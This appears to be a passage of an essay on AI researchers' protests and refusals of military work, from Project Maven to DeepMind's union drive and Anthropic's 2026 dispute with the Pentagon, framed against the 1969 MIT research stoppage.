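The objection raised at MIT, that others can replace those who opt out, also came up at Google as "If we don't build it, someone else will." Kim answered that refusal at one company encourages workers at the next. This seemed right for a few weeks. Within a month of Greene's announcement, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written letters against contracts with immigration agencies. Those letters show that protest can spread between companies, but for Kim's argument to hold, refusal would have to spread to every firm able to do the job.

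Good evidence from both periods supports the belief that experts carry special weight in public. Belfield himself compared AI researchers to the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the ABM Treaty of 1972. He called that earlier group an "epistemic community", meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and want the same policy. Bethe and several other March 4 speakers belonged to that community. Belfield thought AI researchers had some of the same advantages, such as access to decision-makers and an issue that politicians found new and confusing. He noted that others doubted whether AI researchers agreed enough about military AI to play a similar part.

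In April 2018 about 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not develop such weapons. The Google campaign also had support from outside experts. Kim said that the academics' letter had a "massive effect" because it gave the employees credibility, which suggests that being insiders was not enough.

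The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) outlived the protest it came from. Science for the People also survives, with chapters around the world, but Computer People for Peace lasted only about five years and left Science for the People a mailing list. The networks that Google employees had built over Maven helped to organise the walkout of November 2018, according to Unicorn Riot's *Tech Workers Rise Up*, and more than 20,000 people took part. The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, presents Maven as an early step towards the Alphabet Workers Union. Yet in late 2019 Google fired five employees involved in organising, and it cut back the open meetings and free sharing of information that had made the Maven campaign possible. UCS never had this problem because it did not depend on an employer's internal message boards.

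Belfield expected most of the conditions that favoured AI workers to continue. He wrote that their window of influence "may be shrinking" but was unlikely to close. Some of the people involved were already less confident. Later in 2018, two Google employees who were circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China warned that relying only on staff protests to prevent unethical decisions was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

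### The moral claim

None of this shows that scientists ought to refuse. The protesters' argument for refusal, which has changed little since 1969, is that researchers remain responsible for their work even when somebody else decides how to use it. SACC wanted scientists and engineers to "assert responsibility for the fruits of their research". The signers at Google wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

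Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, extend this to people who have never worked on a military project. They borrow Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject", which means someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it or doing the harm directly. They argue that AI researchers fit this description because military agencies help set the field's agenda through grants, and researchers gain money and status from an industry with close ties to armies. They report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023, around 95 percent of the federal total. They also argue that even grants for "basic" research draw scientists into military plans while sparing them the discomfort of knowing it.

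Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia do not mean to assign guilt. They want researchers to turn down military money where they can, join unions and support direct action, and they acknowledge that a student on a visa risks more than a tenured professor. SACC had called for a stoppage because of a similar objection to the whole system. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite Science for the People and the Maven campaign as models. They also cite a 1985 article by Weizenbaum, one of the March 4 sponsors, but not the stoppage.

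So broad an idea of responsibility gives little help in deciding what to refuse. Even if nearly everyone in the field is implicated, a researcher still needs some way to tell a targeting system from a translation tool. Bethe's objection that scientists should not decide for a democracy also stands. Google's staff could answer it in a way that most people at MIT could not. Many were not American, and Kim said that some came from regions where American forces had been extremely destructive. These employees saw no reason to defer to Washington, and a New York Times opinion article appealing to American national security made little impression on them.

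AI researchers as a group seem to have objected to fewer kinds of military work than the activists did. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. *How Gaza Broke Big Tech's Campus Pipeline* (Khan, 2026) describes science and engineering students turning away from jobs at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but its interviews with activists cannot show how common that is.

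Maven was hard to place on that scale. Greene presented it as a way to analyse footage without attacking anyone. The academics who supported the employees warned that such tools were "poised to become a basis for automated target recognition and autonomous weapon systems" (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). A researcher who opposed autonomous weapons but accepted logistics work could have supported or opposed Maven, depending on whose description they believed.

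## Military AI contracts since 2024 and the case against the precedent

In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Anyone who cites 1969 or 2018 as a model now has to answer four objections: companies have learned to resist their staff, other firms take the work that one firm refuses, decisions about defence belong to elected governments, and a company is not a university.

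### Leverage

In April 2024 Google employees staged sit-ins at the company's New York offices and in the Californian office of Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud. They wanted Google to cancel Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. *Google Fired Us for Protesting Its Complicity in the War on Gaza* (Khatami, Montes and Sim, 2024), written by three of the protesters, says that staff had first tried petitions, message boards and company meetings, the methods of the Maven campaign. According to the workers, Google fired 30 people straight after the sit-ins and another 20 the following week, including some bystanders. Google said that all of those fired had been "directly involved in disruptive activity".

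Other employers reacted similarly. Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr the day after Nasr organised a vigil on its campus for people killed in Gaza. Lazare also reports that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, banned company-wide discussion of the "Middle East conflict" in March 2025 and immediately fired an employee who challenged the ban. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers in American newspaper reports up to March 2025, 22 of them about Palestine or war. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and have fallen since. That fall may only mean that editors lost interest, so the firings are better evidence that protest has become harder.

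Google had also broken an earlier promise about military work. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Google agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that no military would use the laboratory's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI DeepMind built. The board met once. Hassabis, who had said AI researchers should "vote with their feet", defended the 2025 change by citing "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties" and the need to work with governments.

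Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In a later letter, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of all classified work. Google still signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

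A much smaller share of the workforce signed these letters than had signed the Maven letter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018, and about 4,000 people, or 4.7 percent, signed the Maven letter. Alphabet had about 190,000 employees at the start of 2026, so the 600 signers of the letter to Pichai were 0.3 percent of the workforce, and the 1,000 signers of the earlier letter were 0.5 percent. Fear may explain some of the decline, since Google had not yet fired 50 people over a protest when employees signed the Maven letter. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had also weakened their position.

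Protest has still helped win a partial concession. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists revealed that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Nasr's group had campaigned for this and claimed a share of the credit, but the press investigation looks like the more immediate cause. The group itself said that most of Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military continued.

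### The DeepMind union

Staff at DeepMind in London have responded by organising. In spring 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there supported asking Google to recognise their union alongside Unite, though the rest of the staff did not vote. The union's supporters want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that workers' leverage had never been very direct, and came from making controversial projects too costly to continue.

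Google rejected the request in May but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service (Reuters, 2026). The talks went badly. According to WIRED, human resources staff twice interrupted an employee who was reading out a letter in which union supporters accused Google of closing or altering internal chat groups to stifle discussion. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot had not taken place by December 1, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that organisers hoped more than half of the office's 1,200 staff would vote.

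Google has been more accommodating to Prospect, a union that wants a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. According to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026), Google agreed in November to let Prospect recruit in its British offices, three days after a new law gave unions a right of access.

Winning the ballot would not settle the dispute over military contracts. British law entitles a union recognised in this way to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* is limited to those subjects. DeepMind's managers already argue that bargaining cannot cover which contracts people work on. The organisers would have to win their main demands by other means, though they would at least have an organisation that Google could not close down the way it can close a chat group.

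Some Google staff have considered "research strikes" on products such as Gemini. They would hold back only significant improvements, according to Computer Weekly, and Lovely quotes a Guardian report that they would avoid detection by continuing with less important updates. The organisers of March 4, by contrast, announced their day weeks ahead and wanted as many people as possible to notice it. A secret slowdown might hurt Google more, but it would not persuade anyone outside the company. Managers would also have no reason to offer anything to end a strike they had not noticed, so the strikers would have to reveal it at some point.

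Nobody has yet reported such a strike. The closest case was that of Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who acted alone. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using a combination of sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October.

The organisers' leverage may not last. Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI researchers are close to the height of their power, because they are trying to build systems that can do AI research, which would let companies replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. Some people in the industry were then predicting this by the end of the year, but Lovely expected it to take longer. Researchers could lose leverage well before automation was complete, since a company that needed fewer of them could more easily do without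 those who objected. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that this was a reason to unionise now. They think DeepMind would currently struggle to replace them, and they point out that it has not laid anyone off in years.

### Substitution

Project Maven continued without Google, much as Draper Laboratory kept designing missile guidance after MIT divested it. Lovely writes that Palantir took over the work, while Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft. Both could be right, since Maven has had several contractors. The Pentagon later used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in classified settings through Maven. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that Claude helped analyse data for American strikes on Iran in early 2026, so Maven was probably used in that war.

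By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute. Anthropic was willing to do military work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But it ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. On February 26, Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to this demand, Fortune (2026) reported.

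The government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might help a foreign enemy sabotage military systems. Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal. *The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was the first real test* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the military was still using Claude to help process targets in Iran after announcing that it would drop the model "immediately".

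Anthropic's managers made the decision to refuse, and their refusal was narrower than the one the Maven petitioners had wanted. According to Platformer, Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them. So the case provides little evidence about what workers can achieve, but it shows how quickly a competitor can step in.

Those who favour refusal reply that it can spread until no competitor is left to take the work. In the letter signed at both Google and OpenAI, employees tried to bring this about by asking their own employers to hold to the limits Anthropic had set. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among them Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation. They were defending a rival's right to refuse, which was much safer than refusing work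 themselves. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness.

Staff opinion seems to have had some influence at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon deal. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's safeguards because it "cared about placating employees", and dismissed them as mostly "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone, and as a rival he is not a neutral source. If his claim is right, though, OpenAI's managers thought they needed to placate their staff. Reports soon followed that the company was negotiating further safeguards.

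Refusal did not spread further. By early May, seven companies (Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection) had agreed to classified work on the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic was still in court. Managers at another company who were considering refusal would have seen both outcomes. An appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and at a hearing in May two of the three judges seemed doubtful of the company's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In August, federal district judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon was still applying the label in early September, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk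 Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

### Legitimacy

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended its contract by saying that "we are not elected". He thought people should be "terrified" of a company settling the gravest ethical questions by itself, and said a few days later that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, held that the administration should be able to use the technology for all lawful purposes, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). Bethe had taken much the same view at MIT.

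Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors but thought that "lawful" covered too much. In a leaked memo to staff that Lovely quotes, Amodei wrote that the department can legally buy private data about Americans and use AI to build profiles of their loyalties and movements. By this account, officials offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Kahn agrees in principle that elected officials should set the rules, but points out that Congress had passed no federal AI law in the three years since ChatGPT appeared, and that much of what the military does is secret. Kahn thinks bargaining over contracts is a poor substitute for democratic control but may be better than nothing.

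DeepMind's staff in London can also point out that many of them cannot vote in American elections. One of them told The Guardian that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner", citing the Iran war and the treatment of Anthropic.

Altman's objection is strongest against a supplier that wants to control how an army uses a system the army already depends on. It is much weaker against people who decline to build or sell one, because a government's right to decide on its defence does not oblige any particular engineer to help. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, made a similar distinction. He thought the government had the right to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract, but called the supply chain label "attempted corporate murder".

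The legitimacy objection is also hard to reconcile with the substitution objection. If a competitor will sign within hours, a refusal does not stop an elected government from getting what it wants. Workers would begin to override the government only if those at every capable company refused, and they are nowhere near that.

### Companies and universities

Tenured professors risked little by stopping their research for a day, but company employees can lose their jobs. DeepMind has also required employees to give up the right to criticise it. Liguori published her contract, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company.

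Military work has also become harder to separate from civilian work. At MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, research on missile re-entry was easy to distinguish from research on desalination, and a researcher could move from one to the other. Maven was a separate contract that Google could let lapse. But Gemini is a general-purpose product, and a researcher who improves it may be helping both students and Pentagon analysts. Shaad Hussain, who worked at Cisco on a product for hospitals and universities, never learned for certain whether it was part of the company's business with Israel, according to Lazare. A right to refuse military projects would therefore protect fewer people than it would have at MIT in 1969. This may be why DeepMind's organisers have considered stopping work on Gemini itself.

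In some ways company employees are better placed to refuse than the physicists who stopped work on March 4. Those physicists were mostly not the people building Poseidon, whereas DeepMind's researchers make the product that Google sells to the Pentagon. Liguori told Steinhorn that such AI models need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close. An ethics body and a right to refuse would also give employees some of the freedom that professors already have.

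Chodos, SACC's former chairman, wrote in Inside Higher Ed in 2019 that the tactics of 1969 would not solve scientists' current problems. Chodos was thinking of politicians who disregard scientific evidence, above all on climate change, and not of AI or working for a company. In 1969 the country respected scientists and badly wanted their work, so hinting that they might withdraw it gave them leverage. The AI researchers whom companies and armies now compete for are in this respect more like the scientists of 1969 than the climate scientists of 2019.

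Many of the AI researchers who object most strongly have left. Biddle contrasts Liguori with a wave of others who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. Unlike workers in a stoppage, people who resign can no longer offer to return if their employer meets a demand. They also lose access to colleagues and internal meetings. But they can speak more freely, and sometimes that is enough to make a company act. After Liguori went public, DeepMind began looking at how to amend the lifelong ban on criticism in its existing contracts.
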